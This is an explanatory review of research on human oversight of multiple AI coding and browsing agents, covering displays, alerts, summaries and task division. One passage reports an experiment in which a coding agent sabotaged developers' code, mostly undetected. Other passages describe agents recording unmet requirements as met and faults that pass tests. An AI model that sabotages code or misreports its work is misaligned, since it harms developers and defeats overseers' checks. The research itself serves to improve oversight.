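Atkins, Wood and Rutgers (2002), in *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making*, gave people an inventory task with feedback in either graphs or tables. The graph group performed better, but the table group showed stronger evidence of learning. Response times didn't differ. The table group may have had more room to improve, like Fu and Gonzalez's players with the crowded screen, who eventually caught up. Or people may learn more about a system when they have to work out its trends from numbers. Which explanation is right matters to a supervisor who will use the same display for months, since the display that is easiest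 on the first day might teach her less. The reasons participants gave for their decisions showed that they knew what made the task complex but couldn't deal with it in either format.

People also did well with graphs in a task closer to programming. Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid (1993), in *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, had three groups manage simulated software projects. One group could call up graphs of the relevant variables over time, with a summary table. Another had an hour of training beforehand, and the third had only the current figures. The group with graphs did best, followed by the group with training.

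Sterman's capital-investment game is a harder test for displays, because his players did badly even though every variable was already available to them. Bois describes two attempts to improve the game's display. George Richardson and John Rohrbaugh added the amount of capital wearing out and the shortfall in capacity to the game board. Half of their players improved and half did worse. Edward Howie and colleagues (2000) put all the information on a single screen. Their results were also mixed, although they concluded that better presentation does improve scores. They also tested players' understanding of the game and found large gaps both before and after play. Sterman's players may therefore have had all the information without understanding how the game's economy worked.

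Bois gave Howie's screen to 150 students and varied the help that came with it. Some took a tutorial on how to keep the economy in balance. Some received a card with a rule for ordering capital:

order = 2 × depreciation + shortfall/2 − capital already on order

Depreciation is the amount that wears out each turn. At the start of the game it is 50, there is no shortfall, and 50 units are on order, so the rule gives an order of 50, which replaces the loss. The last term counts pending orders in full, which most of Sterman's players failed to do. Someone who followed the rule throughout would score 67, and the best possible score is 19.

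The tutorial and the rule both improved scores over two games. Even so, the typical second-game score across all groups was about 460, excluding 12 students with extremely high scores. Some students threw the card away or stopped using it partway through. The help made a significant difference only among students who strongly agreed afterwards that they had done their best. Bois concludes that low motivation can hide the value of a good aid, but students who had just played well may also have been more willing to say they had tried.

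Another experimenter redrew the screen of Paich and Sterman's product-launch game using Edward Tufte's principles for presenting data. The results gave some support to the idea that the screen affects performance, and players with the new version appeared to learn more from repeated games. So a clearer display doesn't always reduce learning, though the comparison of graphs and tables might suggest that it does.

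Feedback can also cover too long a period to guide the next decision. In *Feedback design for the control of a dynamic multitasking system*, Neth, Khemlani and Gray (2008) compared a running total of performance with a score for only the latest state, in a task where one person manages several processes at once. They argue that limited feedback, rather than limited capacity, may explain why operators do poorly. A running total barely moves after one good decision late in a session. A supervisor who sees only how many tests have passed all day would have the same trouble judging whether her last instruction helped.

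### Sharing stock levels in the beer game

Beer-game players can't normally see one another's stocks. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) tested whether seeing them would reduce the swings in orders. Eleven teams of four business students played a computer version of the game for 48 simulated weeks. Another 11 teams played the same game with a bar chart of all four companies' stocks, updated weekly. Every player knew that customers' orders varied at random between zero and eight cases, so nobody had reason to suspect a lasting jump in demand.

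The table gives the variance of each company's orders, which is a measure of how widely they swung.

| Player | Variance without the chart | Variance with the chart | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.7 | 10.1 | 6% |
| Wholesaler | 18.6 | 17.0 | 9% |
| Distributor | 47.8 | 23.2 | 52% |
| Factory | 58.0 | 36.4 | 37% |

The improvement came mostly from the players furthest from the customer. Croson and Donohue think these players used the chart to see shortages developing at the companies they supplied and to prepare for the resulting orders. The statistical evidence is only moderate. The overall reduction is significant at the 0.05 level in a one-sided test for a decrease, but narrowly misses that level in a two-sided test, which allows for a change in either direction.

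The chart reduced some of the damage, but it didn't make players better at taking pending orders into account. Without the chart, they gave beer on order about an eighth of the weight they gave beer in stock. With the chart, that rose to about a seventh, and 42 of the 44 players still gave beer on order less weight than beer in stock.

However, the chart showed what each company had in stock or owed to its customer, not the beer in transit, so this wasn't a direct test of displaying pending corrections. Sterman's capital-investment game did display them, but that evidently isn't enough if the player has to remember to subtract them.

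### Predictive displays

A *predictive display* does the subtraction for the operator by showing where a variable should end up once earlier actions have taken effect:

projected value = current value + effects of pending actions

In the margin example, a predictive display would show the supervisor "10 now, 2 after pending changes" at her second look. If she corrected the projected error each time, she would get the results in the stable column of the earlier table without having to keep count herself.

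The projection can be useful even when it is wrong. Suppose the page agent always changes the margin by 50% more than she asks, and the display doesn't account for this. The margin becomes almost 5 pixels too narrow after 100 minutes and 2.3 pixels too wide after 160, but then it settles instead of swinging more and more widely.

If an agent did nothing, the display would show a projected error of 2 for an hour while the margin stayed at 10. The display should therefore show the current and projected values side by side, with the time when the result is due. If that time passes without a change, it should stop counting the correction and mark it as failed.

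Most instructions to a coding agent have no numerical value, so a display can only list them. A display also helps only if the supervisor uses it. Some students ignored the rule on Bois's card, which also subtracted pending orders. A projection that is always on the screen takes less effort to use than a card with three sums, but none of these experiments shows how much more often people would act on it.

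### Moving the idea from plants to software

DURESS suits this kind of display well because its relations come from the laws of physics, which still hold when a part breaks. Vicente and Rasmussen thought that designers could determine what a display should contain by analysis, and that experiments should decide its form. It is harder to rely on analysis for the contents of a software display, because a company may have no complete list of the programs that read a database field. Somebody therefore has to check whether the contents are right.

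Even in a plant, an operator depends on the designer having chosen the right things to display. Vicente and Rasmussen admit that a fault may change the system so that a property the display doesn't show becomes important. If a shoelace breaks, for example, its tension would help explain what happened, but none of the 15 meters measures it. They also intended their display for trained operators who use it every day, and said it couldn't replace training.

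Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2014), in *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, discuss usability concerns and misconceptions that arose as designers, including themselves, applied the approach in other fields. They want to preserve its general lessons and expect the label "ecological" to become redundant as designers concentrate on helping people think productively. Clutter is one obvious usability problem for a supervisor of agents. A map of every link in a large codebase would be far more crowded than the screen that hindered Fu and Gonzalez's beginners, so a practical version might show only the links that the latest changes affect.

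### What the three-agent supervisor would need to see

In the running example, every field that a page reads has to exist in the database under the same name. A display could draw each field as a line from the database to the pages that use it. The line for "phone" would have broken when the agent renamed the field at 10:00. A program can often compare the names in seconds, so the supervisor might have seen the problem almost an hour before the tests reported it.

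By 11:25 she has told the page agent to use the new name, and it has changed the code. The table compares an ordinary status screen with the information she needs.

| Information | An ordinary screen | A more useful display |
|---|---|---|
| Links between agents' work | Three agents, all running | The mailing program still reads "phone", which no longer exists |
| Pending corrections | Page agent: done | Code changed after the 11:05 instruction; no test result before 12:05 |
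| Age of each report | Tests failed at 11:00 | The failure describes the code as it was at 10:00 |

"Done" is misleading here because the agent has finished but the correction is still pending. If the display removed the instruction from the list at that point, nothing would remind her that the red test result predates the repair, and she might send the instruction again.

The age of the test result is also easy to misjudge, because the result arrived 25 minutes ago but describes code that is 85 minutes old. An agent's status report also needs a timestamp, since "running normally" means little if the agent last reported 40 minutes ago.

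The map of links is the hardest part to build. *GRADE* (2026), which represents agents' work as a graph, separates the order in which steps ran from whether one step relied on another. If the page agent starts just after the database agent finishes, the timing alone doesn't justify a link. *GRADE* also notes that an existing kind of graph records what sort of document an agent reads but not which revision. In the example, the revision matters because the pages worked with the database as it was before 10:00.

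A language model could draft the map. In *InconLens* (2026), a tool for diagnosing inconsistent agent behaviour, a model proposes which pieces of information depend on which, and the developer reviews and corrects the proposals. She can question a false link she sees, but she may not notice that one is missing. A map based on what the agents read that morning would omit the monthly mailing program, but a search of all the company's code for "phone" would probably find it. The display should mark any code that nobody has searched, so that it isn't mistaken for code with no links to the database.

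No published experiment appears to have tested a display that shows relations, delays and pending effects on people supervising several AI agents. *OrchVis* (2025) proposes an interface that shows dependencies and conflicts between agents, with an orchestrator that summarizes the details for the supervisor. Users of *ParallelPilot* reported a better understanding of how their tasks depended on one another, but this doesn't show that they caught more faults.

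*AgentGUI* (2026) includes an objective measure of a different skill, searching records of agents' work. Eight people answered questions about one record using a new viewer and about another using an existing dashboard. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with the viewer and 145 with the dashboard. Faster searching would help a supervisor who already suspects the mailing program, but she would first need a reason to look there.

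A better test would plant faults that cross from one agent's work to another's and split programmers into three groups. One group would see an ordinary status screen, another a plain list of the links, pending corrections and ages, and the third a drawing of the same information. If the list worked as well as the drawing, companies could put more effort into finding the links and less into drawing them.

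## Dashboards, alerts and summaries for several agents

A map of links shows a supervisor what a change might break. She also has to notice when an agent has stopped, remember what she told it, and judge the work it reports as finished. Recent experiments have tested tools for these tasks with real coding and browsing agents. The tools help people notice when an agent needs them and get through more work, but help much less with finding mistakes.

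### How developers keep track of parallel agents

For *ParallelPilot*, Tao Long and colleagues at Microsoft Research interviewed 14 people, mostly researchers and research interns, who regularly run several coding agents at once, most commonly three. The interviewees estimated spending 45 per cent of their coding time this way, and they typically started another agent because they were waiting for the first.

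All 14 found that coordinating and monitoring the agents took effort. They had developed five practices to cope, and Long and colleagues built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, to support each practice.

| Practice | What developers did by hand | What the tool adds |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Split goals into small tasks and chose one to watch closely | A planner that proposes an order and assigns tasks to agents |
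| Isolating | Kept agents out of each other's files | Warnings about tasks that would change the same file |
| Logging | Wrote down decisions and results, often in text files | An automatic record of every session |
| Observing | Arranged windows across one or more screens | A dashboard with a card for each task |
| Triaging | Watched for an activity symbol to stop moving | Cards that change colour when an agent needs attention |

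The developers looked for four signs that an agent needed them: it had finished, asked a question, hit an error or taken unusually long. They most often missed questions and errors, which needed the fastest response. Cummings and Mitchell's drone operators had the same trouble. They lost far more time to problems they hadn't noticed than to problems waiting in a queue.

The planner distinguishes two reasons for not running a pair of tasks at the same time. If one task needs the other's result, it has to wait for that result. If both would change the same file, either can go first as long as they don't overlap. The log has three levels of detail: a complete record, a medium-length account of decisions and progress, and a one-line summary for the dashboard. Each agent's card is blue while the agent is working, blinks yellow when the agent has a question, and turns green when the agent reports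 that it has finished. To answer a question, the developer clicks through to the agent's window.

### More tickets, but no test of quality

Long and colleagues then tested the tool with 16 developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each developer had 20 minutes to complete six tickets (small programming tasks) using GitHub Copilot with ParallelPilot, and another 20 minutes to complete six tickets on a different application using Copilot alone. Half started with ParallelPilot. Each set of tickets included two that changed the same file and two that depended on each other.

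| Measure (averages, except the second row) | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Developers who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
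| Feeling in control of the agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. With only 16 people, the experiment could have missed a small improvement in control, but any improvement it found there was clearly much smaller than the improvement in noticing.

Neither condition required developers to review code or merge the agents' changes. The researchers checked only that the code contained changes matching the tickets reported as complete. The 63 per cent rise in tickets per minute is therefore a gain in throughput, and the code for some of the extra tickets may be faulty. Even if all the code is sound, reviewing it would reduce the gain. If review took three minutes per ticket with or without the tool, adding that time to the average sessions would reduce the gain to about 27 per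 cent, because the tool speeds up only the work before review.

Nine of the 16 developers said the tool made no difference to how easily they could verify the agents' work. Some felt they knew the work less well, and one described "giving up my internal representation" of it. Two others said that checking each window by hand had refreshed their memory, because they had to reconstruct what every agent was doing. The dashboard removed a chore that had kept them familiar with the work, much as automation deprived Bainbridge's operators of practice.

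The experiment can't separate the planner's contribution from those of the log and the dashboard. Developers may also be able to get some of the benefit without ParallelPilot. Six of the eight developers who used it first said they later applied what they had learned when working without it, for example by asking Copilot which tickets would change the same file.

### What alerts do to attention

The dashboard's blinking cards are alerts, and alerts can change where people look. In *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024), 22 participants, mostly students, had to keep three or six simulated robots on their planned paths. Every five seconds a robot veered off, and six seconds later it either returned by itself or stopped. In half of the rounds, a list beside the map showed a warning next to any robot that had strayed. In the other rounds, participants had to spot the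 stray robot on the map.

With six robots, the warnings cut the median number of stopped robots from two to zero, and people reacted about two seconds sooner. With three robots they reacted about one second sooner, and the number of stops didn't change significantly.

More than half of the participants said that when they had warnings, they stopped watching the robots on the map and used it mainly to steer them back. Bahodi and colleagues conclude from interviews that people lost their overview of the group, though they didn't measure situation awareness. The change of strategy is understandable, because every robot that strayed triggered a warning and someone who ignored the map missed very little.

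A supervisor of coding agents has no such guarantee, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may not raise an alert. If she learns to look only at yellow cards, she will miss a serious mistake on a blue one.

Participants also thought more highly of the robots when there were six of them. The total number of deviations was the same in every round, so each of the six went wrong half as often. People were also slowest to react when they had six robots and no warnings, which gave more of the robots time to correct themselves. One participant reported trusting the robots more after seeing this. An overloaded supervisor of AI agents could likewise see problems resolve themselves before she gets to them and wrongly conclude that the agents need little supervision.

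### Which request to answer first

When several alerts arrive together, a supervisor has to choose between them. Suppose request A costs c(A) for every minute it waits and takes t(A) minutes to answer, and request B costs c(B) and takes t(B). If she answers A first, B waits an extra t(A) minutes, at a cost of c(B) × t(A). If she answers B first, the extra cost is c(A) × t(B). She should therefore start with A if

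c(A)/t(A) > c(B)/t(B)

With more than two requests, she works from the highest ratio to the lowest. In this invented example, three requests arrive almost together, in the order shown.

| Request | Cost per minute of waiting | Minutes to answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review a finished web page | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Stop the database agent, which is writing bad records | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Tell the test agent which browser to use | 1 | 1 | 1 |

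If she takes them in order of arrival, the database agent waits 10 minutes and the test agent waits 13, for a total weighted delay of 73. Following the ratios reduces the total to 7, because the test agent waits only 3 minutes and the page waits 4.

The calculation is easy once somebody has estimated the harm, but alerts are often a poor guide to it. A request for permission to delete a table sounds alarming, but the agent does no harm while it waits for an answer, whereas an agent writing bad records is doing harm and may not have sent a message.

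A finished change that holds up two other agents is more urgent than one that holds up none. ParallelPilot's planner stars a task if completing it would free an agent for the next task. The experiment didn't test whether the stars improved developers' choices.

### False alarms and alarm floods

Serious faults are rare, so many alerts will be false even if the program that raises them is fairly accurate. Suppose three agents take a total of 200 steps in a morning and four of those steps are seriously wrong. A program that catches three of the four and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other steps produces about 13 alerts, of which about ten are false.

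In the research that Bahodi and colleagues review, false alarms reduced people's trust in a system. In one driving study, frequent early warnings of a skid left people less confident in the system than late ones did, perhaps because nothing seemed wrong when the early warnings came. But an alert that comes too late is useless, so designers can't solve the problem by delaying alerts until a problem is certain.

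People also disregard correct alerts. *ParallelPilot* cites an experiment by Jingheng Ye and colleagues in which more than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that sabotaged their code, and 94 per cent failed to detect the sabotage. Even when a monitoring program explicitly warned them, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code, and some said they hadn't dwelt on the alerts.

Process plants have long had too many alarms. The industry standard ISA-18.2 treats an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes as acceptable and about two as the most that an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes is an *alarm flood*, in which operators are likely to miss important alarms. Five coding agents that each need help every 15 minutes would together produce an average of 3.3 requests every ten minutes, which is above the limit of about two.

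That comparison is rough because the rate of alarms people can handle depends on what each alarm requires of them. Bahodi's participants dealt with stray robots at a rate of 120 in ten minutes, but each correction took only a few clicks and each round lasted two and a half minutes. A plant operator, or a programmer whose agent reports a failing test, may have to work out what has gone wrong.

Even when the average number of requests for help is low, many agents can ask at once, as Waymo found during the San Francisco power cut. A dashboard could help by grouping requests with the same cause, so that ten agents stopped by one expired password produce a single alert.

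### Catching up after an interruption

Answering one agent interrupts a supervisor's work with another, and when she returns to the second agent she has to find out what she missed. Long and colleagues interviewed a developer who, after concentrating on one window, could no longer remember what he or she had told Copilot in another.

In 2005, Mark St. John and colleagues studied people who monitored a simulated airspace and had to identify important changes after an interruption. People recovered better with a table that listed the changes than with a high-speed replay, which showed events in the order they happened. A replay takes time to watch, and the viewer has to search for the few events that matter among many that don't.

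A record that lists every step of an AI agent's work has the same drawback as a replay. *Magentic-UI* (2025) presents an interface for an agent that browses the web and can work on several tasks at once. The interface shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, screenshots and summaries. In the first of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company used the interface to run three tasks at the same time. They liked having screenshots to return to but found the record long and repetitive. Several wanted to see what had changed when the agent revised its plan.

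ParallelPilot's session log is closer to a list of changes than to a replay, because it extracts decisions and progress from the full conversation. Developers rated the log 5.09 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 6.88 for the dashboard. They had little time to forget anything in a 20-minute session, so the log might be more useful to someone who returns to an agent after a lunch break. No study has yet compared a replay with a list of changes for people supervising AI agents.

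### How much an agent should explain

An agent can also report why it chose a plan and how sure it is that the plan will work. Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested such reports in 2016 with 30 people who directed unmanned vehicles with a software agent's help. The agent proposed two plans and recommended one of them, sometimes wrongly. Participants made better choices when it gave its reasons, and better still when it also gave its predictions and uncertainties. The extra information didn't increase their workload or slow them down.

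That agent had a narrow task, so a few symbols and sentences could cover what mattered. A language-model agent may take hundreds of steps on the web, so choosing what to show is harder. One task in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In another task, according to the record, the agent had added three items to a shopping basket. The participant believed this, although the basket contained two.

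For the second study, the researchers tried three ways of summarising a finished run. A *flowchart* showed the agent's steps. A *citation* summary described the result in sentences linked to screenshots. A *specification* listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, for example that a museum member would bring no guests. Participants correctly rejected 39 per cent of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the citation summary and 65 per cent with the specification. Each format came with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to easier tasks.

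People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages people to judge an answer by the process, but an agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a price in one of them. A list of assumptions shows them where the answer could have come out differently.

The third study tested a new interface that combined the specification with the full record, so that clicking on a requirement brought up the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the new interface and four with the ordinary one. They found errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Accuracy hardly changed: they judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the ordinary one.

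The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The two extra correct judgements came from participants no longer rejecting right answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new interface (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

The tick marks may have added to that confidence. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if it wasn't, as an automatic summary might. Some of the agent's mistakes therefore looked like confirmed facts. The estimates are imprecise because the study had only 12 participants, and people could also search the web, which may have evened out their accuracy. Still, an interface that lets people check faster and feel surer without catching more errors could make a busy supervisor less careful.

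Showing more of the agent's reasoning as it works isn't an easy solution. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* felt that following an agent too closely would turn a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". But the paper also cites earlier research in which people preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only the final result, since one early error can spoil everything after it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a middle course called batch review, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and then presents all its changes together. For the renamed field, the supervisor would see the database change beside the page changes it requires, and might notice that the mailing program was missing from the batch.

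According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a comparison of ways to oversee computer-using agents found that the choice of method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well users corrected them. An interface may therefore help more by having the agent stop before a risky step than by explaining the step afterwards.

### Faults that pass the tests

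Most dashboards show whether an agent's code has passed its tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined what people do when the tests pass but the code is wrong. They asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a set of automatic checks, and in two it passed them despite a planted fault. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

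Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Experienced Python programmers did better than beginners, but frequent users of AI agents did no better than infrequent users.

A visible failure seems to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one that had failed its checks, but in only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases involved six people, and some faults were much harder to find than others. The difference remained when Dissanayake and colleagues allowed for difficulty, but it needs a larger test. If that test confirms it, an alert about one agent might make a supervisor more careful only for the next piece of work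 she reviews.

Telling people what they missed may have a longer effect. Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before they began the other three, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent, though practice could account for some of the increase. Their confidence barely changed, so they hadn't become noticeably better at judging their own work.

In this experiment, people who fixed a hidden fault spent 62 per cent of the task without typing, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed it. They also took longer, at 10.8 minutes instead of 5.8. The pauses probably included time spent reading the code and thinking about it. A company that used typing to measure its supervisors' attention would therefore often flag the more careful reviewers as inattentive.

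### Three months of oversight

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI system's marking of student tests and then designed the interface they would have liked. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every one and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred approaches such as looking for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline marks. An hour in a laboratory is too short, however, to show how people feel about supervising AI once it has become routine.

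The workshops led to 12 design considerations, grouped under five qualities of good work: it should be stimulating, let people develop and feel competent, give them some freedom, connect them with others and place tolerable demands on them. The argument for including these qualities in a theory of oversight is that a bored or discouraged person will eventually stop looking carefully.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months to see which of these qualities an interface could improve. An AI assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises, over 2,493 interactions. Each tutor read at least five of its conversations a week and commented on how it should have behaved. The task was similar to supervising several coding agents in its volume and repetitiveness, but it lacked the time pressure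 and linked work because the tutors reviewed separate conversations after they had ended.

After six weeks the tutors found the work manageable but dull, and they didn't know whether their comments had any effect. In week nine, the researchers made six changes.

| Change | How it turned out |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to review | Tutors valued the control and could pick more interesting cases |
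| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Created a sense of community |
| Replies to tutors' comments | Welcome, but too infrequent |
| One update to the assistant based on tutors' comments | Gave the work more purpose, but tutors wanted continual updates |
| Messages to students | Let tutors respond to specific problems, but students couldn't reply |
| A way to save conversations for later | Little discussed; one tutor saved cases to talk over with colleagues |

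The filter comes closest to what a supervisor of several agents needs, because it lets her decide where to direct her attention. The risk is that the most stimulating conversations aren't necessarily the ones with the worst faults. The study didn't measure whether tutors found more faults after the changes, and they used the new interface for only about three weeks, so some of its appeal may have been novelty.

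Better screens couldn't resolve the tutors' doubts about whether their comments mattered. Those doubts were reasonable, because the lecturer had decided to test the quality of the comments before letting them change the assistant regularly. Until then, the interface would often have no effect to report.

The tutors also disagreed about how the assistant should behave. One said that after seeing a problem in one chat, "in another chat I see it as the opposite". Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can show overseers where they disagree and help them discuss it, but the people responsible for the system must set the standard. Supervisors of coding agents can have the same problem. If one programmer rejects any change to a shared field name and another approves it whenever the tests pass, a dashboard can display both decisions, but their company has to decide which rule the agents should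 follow.

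## Dividing work so that fewer effects cross between agents

A company rule about shared field names gives supervisors less to disagree about, and it can also prevent some problems. If only the database agent may rename a field, and it must update everything that reads the field at the same time, fewer of its changes will disrupt the other two agents' work. A good division of work prevents some of the effects between agents that a supervisor would otherwise rely on displays and alerts to notice.

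### Parts that are almost separate

*The architecture of complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the standard account of why some systems divide well. Simon imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms let a little through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out within hours, but the rooms take days to even out with one another. An engineer could study one room for an afternoon and ignore the others. Over a week, she would have to allow for the other rooms, but would need only their average temperatures.

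Simon called such a system *nearly decomposable*. *Chapter 8*, a set of University of Colorado course notes, describes the interactions among the subsystems as "weak but not negligible" and the links inside a subsystem as generally stronger than those between subsystems.

In the three-agent example, clearing ten faults took 100 repairs when each fix to the database or the pages caused 0.9 faults in the other. If each fix caused only 0.1 faults, clearing the ten would take about 11 repairs, and the supervisor could almost treat the database and the pages as two separate jobs.

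Paul Cilliers, who introduced a reprint of Simon's paper, thought this a little optimistic. He wrote that the links across a system's divisions are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way. Software partly supports his view, because a link that is weak on average can still occasionally do a lot of damage. The database and the web pages may run for months without affecting each other, and then one renamed field breaks every page.

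### What separate copies postpone

The supervisor could loosen the links between her three agents in several ways, and each leaves something over.

| Measure | What it prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Settle the database format before the agents start | The page agent looking up a name that the database agent has changed | Programs that nobody thought of; a format that turns out to be wrong |
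| Give each agent its own copy of the code | One agent's half-finished changes breaking another's work | Copies that go out of date; conflicts that appear when the agents merge their changes |
| Merge all changes through one set of tests | Changes that fail a test reaching customers | Faults that no test covers; a queue for the tests |

Programmers usually make the separate copies with git, a program that tracks versions of code and can give each agent its own folder. *Claim Plane* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to declare their changes before making them, points out that separate folders don't make two changes compatible. Git reports a conflict when two agents have edited the same lines. But if one agent renames a field in the database code and another adds page code that uses the old name, git merges both changes without reporting a conflict, even though the old name no longer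 exists.

Separate copies can also lengthen the feedback delay. When the agents shared one copy, the supervisor saw the effect of the 10:00 rename at 11:00. If each agent instead works in its own copy and merges at 15:00, the tests fail at 16:00. This spares customers the broken page, but the page agent spends five more hours building on the old name.

Merging more often shortens that delay until the tests become the bottleneck. If the agents finish 12 changes an hour and a full test run takes an hour, each run has to cover about 12 changes. When a run fails, the supervisor doesn't know which change caused it. She can test half of them, then half of those still in question, and so on, but that could take four more runs, or half a working day. Running several sets of tests at once would help, as would smaller tests for the most important links, such as a check that every field a page reads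 exists in the database.

### Planning around the links between tasks

A planner can use the links to decide which agents should work at the same time. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) describes a planner that starts from lists of the files each task will change and the formats it relies on. It puts tasks that would change the same file into different batches. If one task relies on a format that another will change, the change merges first, and the agent doing the dependent task learns the new format before starting. *ParallelPilot*'s planner separates the same two cases. In the running example, the page agent would have known about "phone_number" from the start.

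Muku tested this with live agents. One agent replaced an invoice field that held dollars with one called "amountCents" that held whole cents. A second agent, working in its own copy of the code, wrote code to add up the invoices. The two sets of changes always merged without conflicts, so the test was whether the total still worked.

Claude Opus 4.8 failed in all 15 runs with no coordination, and in all 15 when the second agent got a vague warning that a teammate might be editing something it used. With the planner, it succeeded in all 15. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in three of five runs with the planner and in none without it. A stronger model didn't make up for the missing information, because nothing in the second agent's copy of the code showed the change.

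The planner has less to do with this result than it seems. It gave the second agent the exact new format, while the warning gave no details, so a late but precise warning might have worked too. Muku acknowledges this, and also acknowledges that people wrote the lists of files and formats by hand. The planner would not have accounted for the monthly mailing program if nobody had listed it.

Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, tackle a different question, which is how many agents to use and what to give each of them. They score a division of the work as

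T = W + α × C

Here W is the time the longest chain of work takes, given that some tasks must wait for others and each agent does one thing at a time. C is the total strength of the links between tasks that belong to different agents, and α is the weight given to C.

For example, suppose there are four tasks of 30 minutes each. B needs A's result and D needs C's. Handing a result to another agent takes 20 minutes, and α is 1. One agent working alone scores 120. Four agents score 100, because B and D still have to wait for A and C, and there are two handovers. Two agents score 60 if each takes a linked pair. If one takes A and C and the other takes B and D, they score 130, which is worse than a single agent, so the grouping of tasks matters more here than the number of agents.

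Yang and colleagues' program, Co-Coder, builds its map of links by having a language model list what each file will define and import. It sets aside files that link to many others, groups the rest by the strength of their links, and gives each group to one agent. An agent starts on a file as soon as that file's dependencies are ready. The table shows averages for 18 larger Python projects, using GPT-5 mini throughout.

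| Division of work | Tests passed | Minutes | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent writes everything | 20.1% | 46 | $1.03 |
| One agent per file | 23.3% | 30 | $1.65 |
| Claude Code's agent teams | 16.3% | 11 | $0.38 |
| Linked files grouped (Co-Coder) | 34.1% | 22 | $0.67 |

On ten smaller projects, grouping files raised the share of tests passed from 56.8 to 68.1 per cent and saved time and money. It tended to help most in projects with many links per file. But if almost every file depends on almost every other, Co-Coder puts them all in one group and a single agent does the work.

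The comparison with Claude Code's teams is the weakest. Claude Code ran another company's model through an adapter, and on one project it spent two cents and passed no tests, so some of its runs may have stopped early.

In other experiments, dividing the work improved the result but took longer. In Geng and Neubig (2026), *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, a manager agent maps the dependencies, gives "engineer" agents their own copies of the code, and merges their work after they test it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 building Python libraries, the score rose from 53.1 for a single agent to 59.1 for a manager and four engineers. The run took 26 minutes instead of 12 and cost four times as much.

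The two results conflict less than they appear to. Yang and colleagues excluded testing from their reported times, while Geng and Neubig attribute their system's slowness partly to merging tested changes one after another. A supervisor who has to wait for tests should expect something closer to the slower figure.

Geng and Neubig also tested how much the separate copies helped. When the engineers shared one folder and the manager only told them to keep out of each other's files, the score for the libraries was 56.1, about halfway between the scores for a single agent and for engineers with separate copies. On a second task, reproducing research papers, engineers sharing a folder scored slightly lower than a single agent (55.5 against 57.2), while engineers with separate copies scored 63.3. The papers came with no file structure, so it was harder to tell in advance who would need which file.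 Going from four engineers to eight lowered the score for the libraries.

Some planners revise the map of dependencies as the agents work. The review *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) found no controlled result showing that this beats a fixed schedule on real code. It describes inaccurate dependencies as the main risk, which fits the mailing program.

These experiments show that a better division of work can produce better code, but no human supervised the agents. A better division would probably also leave a supervisor with fewer conflicts to sort out, though nobody measured that.

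### One supervisor per agent, or a shared pool

A company with several supervisors also has to decide who supervises which agents. It can assign each agent to one person or let everyone answer requests from a common pool. Brehmer, who built the fire-fighting microworld, pointed out that when each person controls only some of the resources, nobody sees the whole task, and people have to talk to each other to coordinate. Both arrangements have to deal with this difficulty.

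In queueing theory, agents wait less when supervisors share a pool of them. In the earlier queueing example, an agent waits 2.4 minutes on average when its supervisor has four agents. If two such supervisors share all eight agents, the average wait falls to 1.4 minutes, because one supervisor is less likely to be idle while the other has a queue.

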